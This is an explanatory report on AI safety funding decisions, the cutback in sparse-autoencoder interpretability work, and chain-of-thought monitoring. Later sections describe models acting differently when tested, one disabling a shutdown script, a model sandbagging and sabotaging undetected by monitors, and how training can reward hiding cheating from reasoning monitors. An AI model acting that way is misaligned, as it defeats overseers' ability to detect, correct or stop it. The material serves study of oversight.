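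The last row adjusts for dilution. When a start-up issues new shares, its early investors own a smaller part of it, and Timaeus would have gone through three more rounds between 2023 and the merger. Manifund chose 20% as a cautious figure. Roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, so the true credit could well be higher. But the conditional part of the grant, which Resolution has yet to earn, is large enough by itself to determine whether the claim holds.

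A bigger problem is that every row measures money rather than research results. A start-up's investors profit when customers or other investors value the company, and customers can usually tell whether a product works. Coefficient Giving's grant, by contrast, is a forecast that Resolution's research will turn out well. If the forecast is wrong, Timaeus will still appear in Manifund's accounts as a 53-fold success. A small funder could get more such successes by learning to predict what Coefficient Giving likes.

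One proposal from Manifund's readers would strengthen that incentive by having a large funder repay any small funder that had supported the same organisation earlier. Small funders would then have a reason to move quickly on projects they expect the large one to approve. This would help with "funder chicken" but do little for a method that the large funder has misjudged.

Some of Manifund's other examples are better evidence because people used what the grants produced. A $190,000 grant paid for a set of questions about dangerous knowledge that became the standard benchmark for research on "unlearning", or removing such knowledge from a model. Another $2,500 went to Neuronpedia, which dropped its original idea for a game and built tools that Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use to study the inside of models. A $25,000 grant let the researcher Joseph Bloom release a software library for sparse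 autoencoders. But tools can be widely used even when the method they support disappoints, as sparse autoencoders did in Google DeepMind's tests.

Manifund's better argument for spreading money among many grantmakers is that each knows a limited number of people and subjects. It expects that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. In 2025, 13 people gave away $2 million this way, and those who chose well could get larger budgets. This is a tiny counterweight to Coefficient Giving, which committed over 170 times as much in August 2026 alone.

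### ARIA's plan for guaranteed safety

ARIA, an agency the British government created to support high-risk research, gives an unusually open account of how a funder stopped a large safety project. The project, Safeguarded AI, is a £59 million attempt to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, a 2024 notice to applicants, described the goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI systems. The guarantees were meant to be like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

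In outline, the method was for experts to write a mathematical model of part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a specification of acceptable outcomes. An AI system would design a controller for the grid and supply a proof that, according to the model, the controller meets the specification. A small, trusted program would then check the proof. Nobody would have to trust the AI system, because checking a proof is comparatively easy even though finding one can be extremely hard.

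ARIA divided the programme into tools for writing the models and checking the proofs, machine learning to get AI systems to do the work, and real-world applications. It planned to give £18 million, almost a third of the total, to the machine-learning part in a single grant to a new or affiliated British non-profit.

Applying for ARIA's award took a lot of work. ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, though other teams could also apply. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), asked for 30 to 50 pages and evidence that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award.

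As a sensible test of the method, applicants to the call also had to propose a numerical measure for each technical goal and find out how well off-the-shelf tools already did on it. They then had to predict how much their own work and general AI progress would each change the measures over two years, because ARIA wanted to know how much of the improvement would happen anyway.

### Four people stop the £18 million grant

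David Dalrymple, then the programme director, came to think that much of it would. In the interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, he says every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had also exceeded expectations.

Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that they would more likely than not choose no team. The chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that this was possible so close to the deadline, but quickly agreed, as did the chief executive when they called him. The deadline was 1 October, so they probably made the decision around then, well before ARIA explained it in public.

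A decision like this depends on what the project would add. Let p be the chance that a project succeeds, B the benefit if it does, C its cost, and a the chance that somebody else supplies the same capability in time. The project is worth funding when

(1 − a) × p × B > C.

Suppose an £18 million project has a 40% chance of producing £90 million of benefit, for an expected benefit of £36 million. It is worth funding until the chance that others will supply the capability reaches one half. If the same £18 million could produce £27 million of benefit elsewhere, the funder should stop once that chance passes one quarter. The chance can reach either threshold without the team or the method getting worse.

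In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, a new statement of the programme's aims, that ARIA had redirected the £18 million to the tools, to broaden them and finish them sooner. By then she had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and he had become an adviser.

I find the argument about AI progress convincing for the technical work but incomplete for the rest of the project. In its call, ARIA allowed up to 10 pages for technical questions and up to 40 for questions about the organisation, such as its legal structure, board and defences against theft. ARIA wanted a secure institution that would develop powerful AI in the public interest, and faster progress at AI companies does not create one.

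Under the original timetable, the new organisation would also have approved the requirements for the tools in 2026 and taken over their code in 2027. ARIA saved £18 million on one part of the programme, but this left the tools without the organisation that was supposed to look after them. Ammann lists the maintenance of their code after the programme ends as an open question.

Ammann gives a second reason for changing course. The original plan was to demonstrate the gatekeeper and so help build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind such safeguards, but she now considers timely international agreement less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, adds that fast progress falsified the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. So besides the machine-learning project being overtaken, part of the reasoning behind the whole programme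 had turned out to be wrong.

Because of that second problem, ARIA also cancelled a planned round of funding for applications such as energy networks, in favour of cybersecurity. It let existing application projects run to their scheduled end, and said it was considering extensions for a few that had made exceptional progress. It left the toolmakers' contracts, funding and objectives unchanged. The cancellation therefore hurt people who were applying or hoping to apply, while researchers who already had grants lost nothing they had been promised.

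ARIA's account comes entirely from its own staff and doesn't cover how those people felt about it. The teams ARIA had paid to prepare proposals were at least partly compensated. Anyone who had written 50 pages unpaid and persuaded a donor to pledge £3.6 million had reason to be annoyed, and might hesitate to apply again. If enough good teams react like that, a funder that stops late loses good future applicants as well as the money it has spent.

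### The cybersecurity projects that followed

In May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for projects that use AI to prove software secure, and made applying much easier. Teams building software needed to write no more than five pages.

The hypothesis is that AI can make formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, practical on a large scale. ARIA's call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), illustrates how hard this has been with seL4, a small operating-system core whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to prove correct. It contrasts this with a recent benchmark in which off-the-shelf language models had to write code that provably met a given specification. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third.

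Those figures give some support to Dalrymple's forecast that general models would become useful for such work without his £18 million. But they come from short benchmark tasks, and the cancelled project also aimed at controllers for physical systems, where the mathematics has to cover uncertain events as well as code. ARIA itself treats the larger claim as unproven. It asks in its invitation to applicants, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, whether these methods can move from securing software in principle to securing critical industrial software at a useful speed and scale.

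The call sets out a direct test that runs in eight-week cycles. For six weeks, a team builds a piece of software and proves that it has certain security properties. An independent group of attackers, which can watch the work throughout, then spends a week trying to break in. In the last week, the team studies the attackers' report and agrees a new target with ARIA.

The attackers matter because software can be unsafe even when its proof is correct. The specification may omit something important, or the attack may use a route that the model left out. ARIA therefore does not allow one organisation to be both builder and attacker. A team that runs from September 2026 to November 2027 would go through about eight of these cycles, each producing evidence about the method from outside the team.

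This goes much further than the conditions on Resolution's grant, which is easier to do here because attackers can try to break into software now, while nobody can yet test a theory of how to align AI systems much more capable than today's. But the eight-week review mainly determines what a team will attempt next. A team could respond to every failure by choosing an easier target, so ARIA will need to look at how ambitious the targets are as well as how many survive.

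ARIA later announced eight projects sharing £22 million, having planned for three to six teams. They include software to contain AI agents and to protect code on millions of Android phones. The call is still open, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* lists the next cut-off as 31 October 2026, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each new team. ARIA warns on its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, that it may make no awards in a given round, pause the call or close it early. Applicants to the cancelled project did not get an equally prominent warning.

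The new direction also suits ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, who took over after the decision to stop. She had run an American military programme called HACMS, in which formally verified software withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a helicopter. Her experience should help ARIA judge the cybersecurity projects, but it could also make it harder for the agency to admit it if they are not working.

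Outsiders will struggle to tell how individual bets turn out. ARIA's *Funded projects* list marks each project on the theory behind the tools as active or closed, but a project can close because it finished its work or because it was making no progress.

Public criticism of ARIA has focused on other matters, such as its awards to American companies. *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, by Amin and Wichers, reports on an investigation into money that the agency gave to American technology companies and venture capital projects. It was unclear whether one company, which received nearly £9 million to develop energy-efficient AI, was still trading. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee on science and technology, questioned how such awards benefit the UK. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in the UK and that its contracts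 protect British interests when it funds foreign teams.

This affects what a public funder has to fear, though none of it concerns Safeguarded AI. The government designed ARIA to be free of bureaucracy, which is why four people could stop an £18 million grant after a few conversations. The same freedom means the agency has fewer procedures to cite in its defence when a grant goes wrong. Stopping a project that has been overtaken is easier to defend, because the agency still has the money.

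### The Alignment Project's smaller grants

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, spreads its money more thinly. In February 2026 its Alignment Project awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, an announcement by the British science and technology department (DSIT). The fund then stood at over £27 million, or about £450,000 per project if the first round had used all of it. A second round was due to open that summer.

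Making many small grants is reasonable when funders don't know which method will work. If each of 60 projects has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. But the projects may share assumptions and fail together, and some methods need more than £450,000 before anyone can tell whether they work. The Alignment Project helps with the second problem by also providing computing power and mentoring from the institute's scientists, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*.

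It also has more backers than Resolution. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the others include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, several charities and ARIA itself. OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, said the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Having several backers protects the fund if one leaves. But the developers among them have an interest in the results, because the funded research might show that a method they already use is weak. Researchers who hope for more of their money or a job with them will know this.

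Small public grants and large private ones can also support each other. About half of Resolution's founding team came from the institute, so public money helped train people whom a private foundation now supports on a much larger scale. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million but did not say how much, if any, would go to the Alignment Project. The institute has one advantage over the other funders here because it tests the most powerful models before their release, and so could try a grantee's method on the systems the method is meant to make safe.

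## Why one laboratory cut back work on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was cutting back its research on sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of its time in 2024. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour, usually by examining the numbers inside it. The team had helped to promote sparse autoencoders but was disappointed by the results when it tested them. It published its evidence and reasoning in enough detail that others could dispute them.

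### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A single number rarely represents a single concept. Models appear to store more concepts than they have numbers by representing each concept as a combination of many numbers, with each number shared among many concepts. Researchers call this superposition, and Olah (2023) named it in *Interpretability Dreams* as the problem Anthropic's interpretability researchers were concentrating on.

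A sparse autoencoder tries to pull the concepts apart. Its encoder converts the list of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, most of which are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the original, x̂, by adding up a fixed direction, d, for each active feature:

f = g(E·x + b)

x̂ = f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + … + fₘ·dₘ + c

Here g turns small and negative values into zero, and the network learns E, b, c and the directions during training. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends that most users choose a version with about 262,000 features, roughly 30 to 60 of which are active on a typical token.

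Training needs no labelled examples. It makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The squared difference is the reconstruction error, which measures how much of the original the network failed to rebuild. The rest is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ for each active feature. Some versions penalise the total strength of the features instead of their number.

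Suppose the network could represent a token with 10 features and an error of 0.20, or with 40 features and an error of 0.10. If λ is 0.005, the losses are 0.25 and 0.30, so training favours using 10 features. If λ is 0.001, the losses are 0.21 and 0.14, so training favours using 40.

A sparse autoencoder's training loss does not reward features that people can understand. Researchers hope that if each description uses only a few features, those features will tend to be meaningful, and they check by reading the text on which a feature is active. One feature of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, responds to mentions of living rooms. But nobody has a list of the concepts a model actually uses, so researchers cannot mark the features right or wrong.

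People hoped to make AI safer by looking inside a model for things its answers might not reveal, such as deception. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, recalls that many people saw sparse autoencoders as a step towards "enumerative safety", which would require an exhaustive and accurate account of what a model computes. When Google DeepMind (2024) released hundreds of free sparse autoencoders under the name Gemma Scope, it compared them to a microscope and suggested that research with them could lead to more robust systems. In an earlier progress report, the Google DeepMind team had listed its two main goals as scaling the method to larger models and doing more basic science on it.

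### The test on harmful prompts

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to test sparse autoencoders on a task that would matter to people with no interest in interpretability, and on which the method had a good chance of doing well. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts, including prompts unlike the training data.

A linear probe uses every number in the list of activations, so it can learn incidental patterns in its training data, such as one group of prompts ending in brackets more often than another. The researchers expected a probe restricted to a few meaningful features to be less prone to this, and so to work better on new kinds of prompt. They trained both types of probe on Gemma 2, then tested them on prompts that differed from the training prompts in almost every way.

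| | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Main sources | HarmBench (harmful), Alpaca (harmless) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only seem toxic, internal chat data |
| Jailbreaks | Four, including role play and a string of odd characters | Two others |
| Instructions that make a harmful text innocent | Count its words, or ignore it | Repeat it in capitals, or find synonyms |

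The researchers used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 unfamiliar ones for testing. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

A probe that used only the best single feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, a probe fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kinds, but it was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

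The laboratory's researchers suspected that their autoencoders were at a disadvantage because they were trained on general text rather than conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on x̂, the autoencoder's reconstruction, to see what information had been lost. Using reconstructions from the original Gemma Scope autoencoders lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, about 27 times as much. A test on familiar prompts alone would have missed most of the problem.

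Smith and colleagues point out that the comparison was somewhat unfair to sparse autoencoders. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts contained questions, and the researchers noticed this because one of the sparse autoencoder's most useful features responded to question marks. They then removed such clues, which presumably also helped the linear probe that beat the sparse autoencoder.

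The researchers are also unsure why the sparse autoencoders did worse than the linear probe. "Harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts that no short list of features can capture, or the autoencoders may have learned the right concepts badly. In hindsight, the researchers doubted whether even an ideal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on this task.

The linear probe's near-perfect score also has limits, because the averaging probe that later failed on very long prompts in the Gemini work was linear too. The 2025 test was good evidence about which method worked better on prompts of ordinary length, but it did not show that the better method was ready for use.

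### Other tests in 2025

A single task might have happened to suit linear probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods on 113 datasets, with tasks including spotting front-page headlines and judging grammar. The study is not fully independent, because Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, was its senior author and Rajamanoharan was a co-author.

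The researchers imagined a practitioner who has five ordinary methods and picks whichever does best on validation data. They then added sparse-autoencoder probes to the options and measured whether the practitioner's results on fresh data improved. Under normal conditions, the practitioner chose the new probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The probes had done better on the validation data than they did on the fresh data.

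Sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage even when data were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, the conditions in which they should have been most likely to help. They also generalised worse than an ordinary linear classifier when the prompts changed. The living-room feature shows one reason, because it was largely tied to English although people had read it as a general concept. It scored 0.99 at recognising the phrase in English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French.

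The choice of baseline made a large difference. Sparse-autoencoder probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers let the probes use the strongest signal from anywhere in the prompt, that figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the researchers built a baseline that could also draw on the whole prompt. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels admit that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better, and that promising results had repeatedly misled them until they looked for a stronger baseline.

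They also compared eight sparse autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer designs reconstructed activations more accurately for the same number of features, but the probes built on them were not significantly better. This is awkward for the research programme, since much of it had aimed at this kind of improvement in reconstruction.

The benchmark *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on a different use, steering, in which a model's activations are changed so that it writes about a chosen concept. The autoencoders did worse than a set of simple baselines. Smith and colleagues also cite a negative result on unlearning, and work by Apollo Research in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than sparse autoencoders did.

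Some of these comparisons may have put sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage because of the layer they examined. A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post argued that a model may represent a concept clearly at one layer and not at another. At the wrong layer, a linear probe can still combine many weak clues, but a probe limited to a few features cannot. Another participant doubted that this made a big difference but called it a "fair point". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), a study from Oxford, also had a limited choice of layers. It tested whether single features could recognise unanswerable questions beyond the dataset on which the researchers had found them, and used the two layers for which Gemma Scope offered suitable autoencoders.

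### What the team stopped and what it kept

Smith and colleagues call the test on harmful prompts disheartening, but not enough by itself to justify a change of direction. In an exchange that Marks copied to the forum where they had posted their results, Nanda gave three reasons for changing his mind: several attempts to use the method had failed, its known defects were accumulating, and the few successes felt contrived or concerned only discovery. He argued that good uses should not be so hard to find if sparse autoencoders were as good as people had hoped.

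One of those defects is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some of the cases a general feature should detect. A feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because the snake feature already covers it. Someone relying on the general feature to catch every case would not know that it had missed some.

The team stopped most of its work on understanding and improving sparse autoencoders, at least for now. It kept using them, especially to investigate puzzling behaviour and faulty datasets. Its researchers moved to comparing models before and after training, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. They said they could return to sparse autoencoders if they saw an important problem on which progress looked possible, or a substantial improvement in the method's main defects.

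The researchers gave up a line of work but kept their jobs, which is close to the separation that Manso's model recommends. The decision was also a judgement about how much effort the method deserved. Smith and colleagues suspected that interpretability researchers had over-invested in sparse autoencoders, which could be useful without justifying the time of much of the field.

That suspicion gave the team a reason to publish, although they thought the material unsuitable for a formal paper. Other groups were still choosing what to work on, and a private decision at Google DeepMind would not have helped them. The post also included unfinished work on an extra penalty, which the team had devised to discourage features that are active on a large share of tokens and are often hard to interpret. The researchers say they would probably have checked the penalty further if they had been continuing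 the work, but they preferred to release it as it was.

The main reason to trust the account is that it went against a year of the researchers' own work and their prediction that the method would win. Once they had changed direction, however, they may also have wanted the change to look right. They deny that they needed to prove themselves useful to Google and say they have a lot of autonomy, but outsiders cannot check this.

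### Pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 the team presented its cutback in sparse autoencoder work as part of a wider change in approach. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* abandons the aim of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and proposes working directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. A researcher begins with a goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests, and then finds a proxy task that can be measured today and should show progress towards the goal. The researcher tries the simplest methods first. Exploratory work gets a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, with at most one extension if it has not yet produced a proxy task.

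The team believes it made significant tactical mistakes in 2024 by pursuing lower reconstruction error, because nobody knew how useful the result would be at a given level of error. It learned much more once it tried to use the features.

The team's leading example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey then subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived that direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses the same case to argue that methods should be judged by how well they perform on tasks like this one.

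An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on even simpler methods. The model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like a desire for self-preservation. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

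The team still thinks sparse autoencoders are useful when researchers don't know what to look for. Researchers have used them to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Once researchers have a specific hypothesis, the team thinks it is better to build a dataset and test the hypothesis with a simpler method.

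Later that month the team released Gemma Scope 2, with new sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that they were responding to a surge of work that used sparse autoencoders to study how models carry out complex behaviour. They trained the autoencoders with a penalty on overactive features, like the one the team had published unfinished in March. The Google DeepMind team repeated that basic research on the method was a low priority, but it was still willing to supply the tool to people who found it useful.

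The company's public language changed much less. Google DeepMind (2025) again called the collection a microscope and hoped it would speed up defences against jailbreaks and hallucinations. The announcement gave little sign that the people who built the tools had lowered their expectations of them.

### The case for carrying on

Some researchers think advocates of the pragmatic approach give up on full understanding too early. Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but speaks only for himself, argues this in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares the usual methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

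Gao disputes the claim that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can replace part of a model with their explanation of it and measure how much performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these measures, so he proposes moving gradually from weaker measures to stronger ones.

Gao's best evidence of progress comes from a method other than sparse autoencoders. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. Gao and his colleagues trained new models with far fewer internal connections and explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. That result supports continuing to aim for full understanding, but it is little evidence for sparse autoencoders, and nobody has shown that the newer method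 works on the largest models. One objection, made in a reply to Gao, is that full understanding is unattainable because a model absorbs so much detail about the world that no person could hold an explanation of it all in mind.

Anthropic has kept working with features but also uses simpler tools. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team of five starts with an interesting question, explores freely with features, probes and steering, and saves objective tasks mostly for the final check. Google DeepMind considers the team unusually successful and credits this partly to good judgement and early access to new models. Researchers without those advantages might explore for months and find nothing.

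Marks objects to the test itself, arguing that even if a sparse autoencoder split a model's activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe limited to a few of them might generalise no better than an ordinary one. The experiment tested whether simple combinations of concepts make robust classifiers, which is a separate question from whether the autoencoder finds those concepts. He would prefer tests in which a person chooses which features a classifier may use, based on what the features mean.

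Marks and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's occupations from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the features related to gender without using data that separated gender from occupation. Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepts that this made the task less impressive, but still thinks the approach could help where no such shortcut exists. One commenter doubted that such cases would arise often, because anyone willing to put so much effort into interpretability could collect better data instead.

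By 2026 there was some evidence that the earlier results had understated how well sparse autoencoders could steer models. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) retested them on the AxBench benchmark, using a better method for choosing and labelling features. The autoencoders then performed nearly as well as the baseline, LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. The poor result of 2025 therefore seems to have been partly due to choosing the wrong features.

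But Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure needs labeled examples of the desired concept, so it loses part of the advantage of an unsupervised method. They also found that very sparse descriptions may not be crucial for steering, which raises doubts about one half of the training objective. Their result does not affect the comparison on harmful prompts, where Google DeepMind's decision looks better in hindsight because work on probes that read activations directly went into Gemini within a year.

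### When failure on one task counts

How much a failure should change someone's mind depends on how likely the method was to succeed if its supporters were right. Suppose there is a 30% chance that sparse autoencoders are a major advance. If they are, they beat the baseline on a given task 60% of the time, and if they are not, 10% of the time. One failure lowers the 30% to

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 16%.

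Four independent failures lower it to about 1.6%. These invented numbers illustrate why Nanda could treat one failure as weak evidence and several as a reason to change course.

If Marks is right that even a perfect sparse autoencoder would have had no special advantage on this task, the chance of success is 10% either way and the estimate stays at 30%. One flaw in the available autoencoders may also explain all four failures, in which case they count as little more than one failure and the estimate should be nearer 16%. Several of the studies used the same Gemma Scope collection, and all the studies began with a concept that people could already name, which is the situation where supervised methods are strongest.

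The evidence is therefore strong enough that a developer choosing a monitor for harmful prompts should start with a linear probe. The evidence against using sparse autoencoders to discover things nobody thought to look for is weaker. Support for the decision to cut back basic research falls between these two in strength, and the decision rests partly on the judgement that discovery alone did not justify so much of the field's effort.

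Who picks the task matters, because supporters of a method can choose one that no serious competitor has attempted, and critics can choose one that a simple method already does almost perfectly. Google DeepMind's choice carries more weight than a critic's would have, since the team believed in the method and stated in advance why it should win. A critical essay, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, describes pure interpretability as a bet that understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can specify beforehand. Because those uses are unspecified, no test chosen in advance can prove the bet wrong, and its supporters have trouble saying when they would give it up.

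Researchers can also test whether sparse autoencoders help with discovery. In the hidden-goal experiment, the researchers searching for the goal did not know what it was, so they could not simply train a probe for it. Marks reports that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning was still a good baseline. Google DeepMind notes that the data contained some obviously suspicious documents, which a real model's training data might not. A harder test would leave those documents out and give teams with and without sparse autoencoders the same time and computing power.

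## What developers do when a safeguard in use becomes unreliable

Google DeepMind could cut back its work on sparse autoencoders by changing a research plan. A developer whose safeguard already protects a product has less freedom, because dropping it could leave a gap that attackers, or the model itself, might exploit. The developer can keep the weakened safeguard as one layer among several, repair it, restrict the model until the protection improves, or change what it has promised to do. OpenAI did the first three within a few months in 2026, and Anthropic rewrote its best-known promise. Chain-of-thought monitoring is the clearest example of a safeguard that weakened while people were relying on it.

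### Why monitors can read a model's reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on the fact that a standard language model passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If a problem needs more sequential steps than those layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. For example, if a model has 100 layers and each performs one step, a plan that takes 1,000 sequential steps has to pass through at least ten tokens, where a monitor may notice it.

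A model's written reasoning is mostly readable because models learn from human writing, but it may be incomplete. A model can do an easy task, including easy misconduct, without writing down its reasoning.

Changes in a model's design can loosen the limit. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI alarmed several safety experts by using looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. A looped transformer passes information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. In the example, four loops would allow 400 steps per token, so the plan could pass through as few as three tokens.

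The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and now runs a forecasting non-profit, told OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that others might go further even if OpenAI did not. Pachocki already knew that reading a model's reasoning was a vulnerable safety method. He and several OpenAI colleagues had co-written a 2025 paper that called it valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo points out.

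### How training can teach a model to hide misconduct

Training can also make the reasoning less informative. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and an automated grader rewards the results. Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 for passing a set of tests, an honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and cheating always passes. A well-meaning developer might have the grader check the model's reasoning and subtract 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions cheating.

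| What the model does | Average reward if the grader sees only the result | Average reward if the grader also reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Once the grader reads the reasoning, silent cheating, where the reasoning doesn't mention the cheating, earns the highest reward. A bigger penalty lowers the reward for open cheating but leaves the reward for silent cheating at 1.

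OpenAI recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Models can still earn more reward by cheating than by honest work, but the grader no longer rewards them for hiding the cheating in their reasoning. People who read the reasoning therefore have a better chance of finding the cheating and repairing the task. OpenAI also advises developers to clean up their training tasks and adjust graders to penalise models that exploit a test environment. A grader that can't see the reasoning has to detect such exploits from the model's actions.

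A developer who repeatedly uses a monitor to select models will still tend to keep whatever misconduct the monitor cannot detect, even if no grader ever reads the reasoning. Suppose a developer trains 100 candidate models, ten of which misbehave, and its monitor can detect the misconduct in eight. Discarding those eight leaves 92 models, only two of which misbehave. This is a real improvement, but the monitor cannot detect the misconduct in those two.

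### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. To measure it, researchers need cases where they already know whether the model misbehaved. They show a monitor the records and count how many bad cases it catches and how many harmless ones it clears.

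One simple way to score a monitor is to multiply the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and clears 95% of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags everything catches every bad case but scores zero, because it clears no harmless ones.

The baseline is a monitor that sees only the model's actions. If it catches 60% of bad cases and clears 95% of harmless ones, it scores 0.57 (0.60 × 0.95). The full monitor, which also reads the model's reasoning, scores 0.76, so reading the reasoning adds 0.19. If the next model's reasoning reveals less and the full monitor catches only 65% of bad cases, its score drops to 0.62. That still looks respectable, but reading the reasoning now adds only 0.05.

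Misconduct is rare in ordinary use, so researchers may have to instruct a model to misbehave and hide it to get enough examples. A model following such instructions may not behave like one acting on its own. Because misconduct is rare, false alarms can also outnumber genuine ones. If 54 of 54,000 tasks involved misconduct, the monitor described above, which catches 80% of misconduct and correctly clears 95% of other tasks, would raise about 43 genuine alarms and 2,700 false ones.

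### Keeping a weaker monitor as one layer

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

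OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking text, and inferred that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that require little reasoning. This fits the explanation above, since a model has to write less down for an easy task. But the remaining risk is still large if harmful actions can also require little reasoning.

OpenAI kept the monitor and extended misalignment monitoring, which looks for unauthorised behaviour by the model itself, to every external use of Astra that involves tools. It described training the model to behave as intended (alignment) as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer.

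Keeping an unreliable safeguard can still be safer than removing it. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task in 1,000. Its sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach, fails to contain one attempt in ten, and its monitor misses one in five. If these failures are independent, harm gets through in one task in 50,000. If the monitor deteriorates and misses three attempts in five, the rate rises to three in 50,000. Removing the monitor would raise it to five in 50,000.

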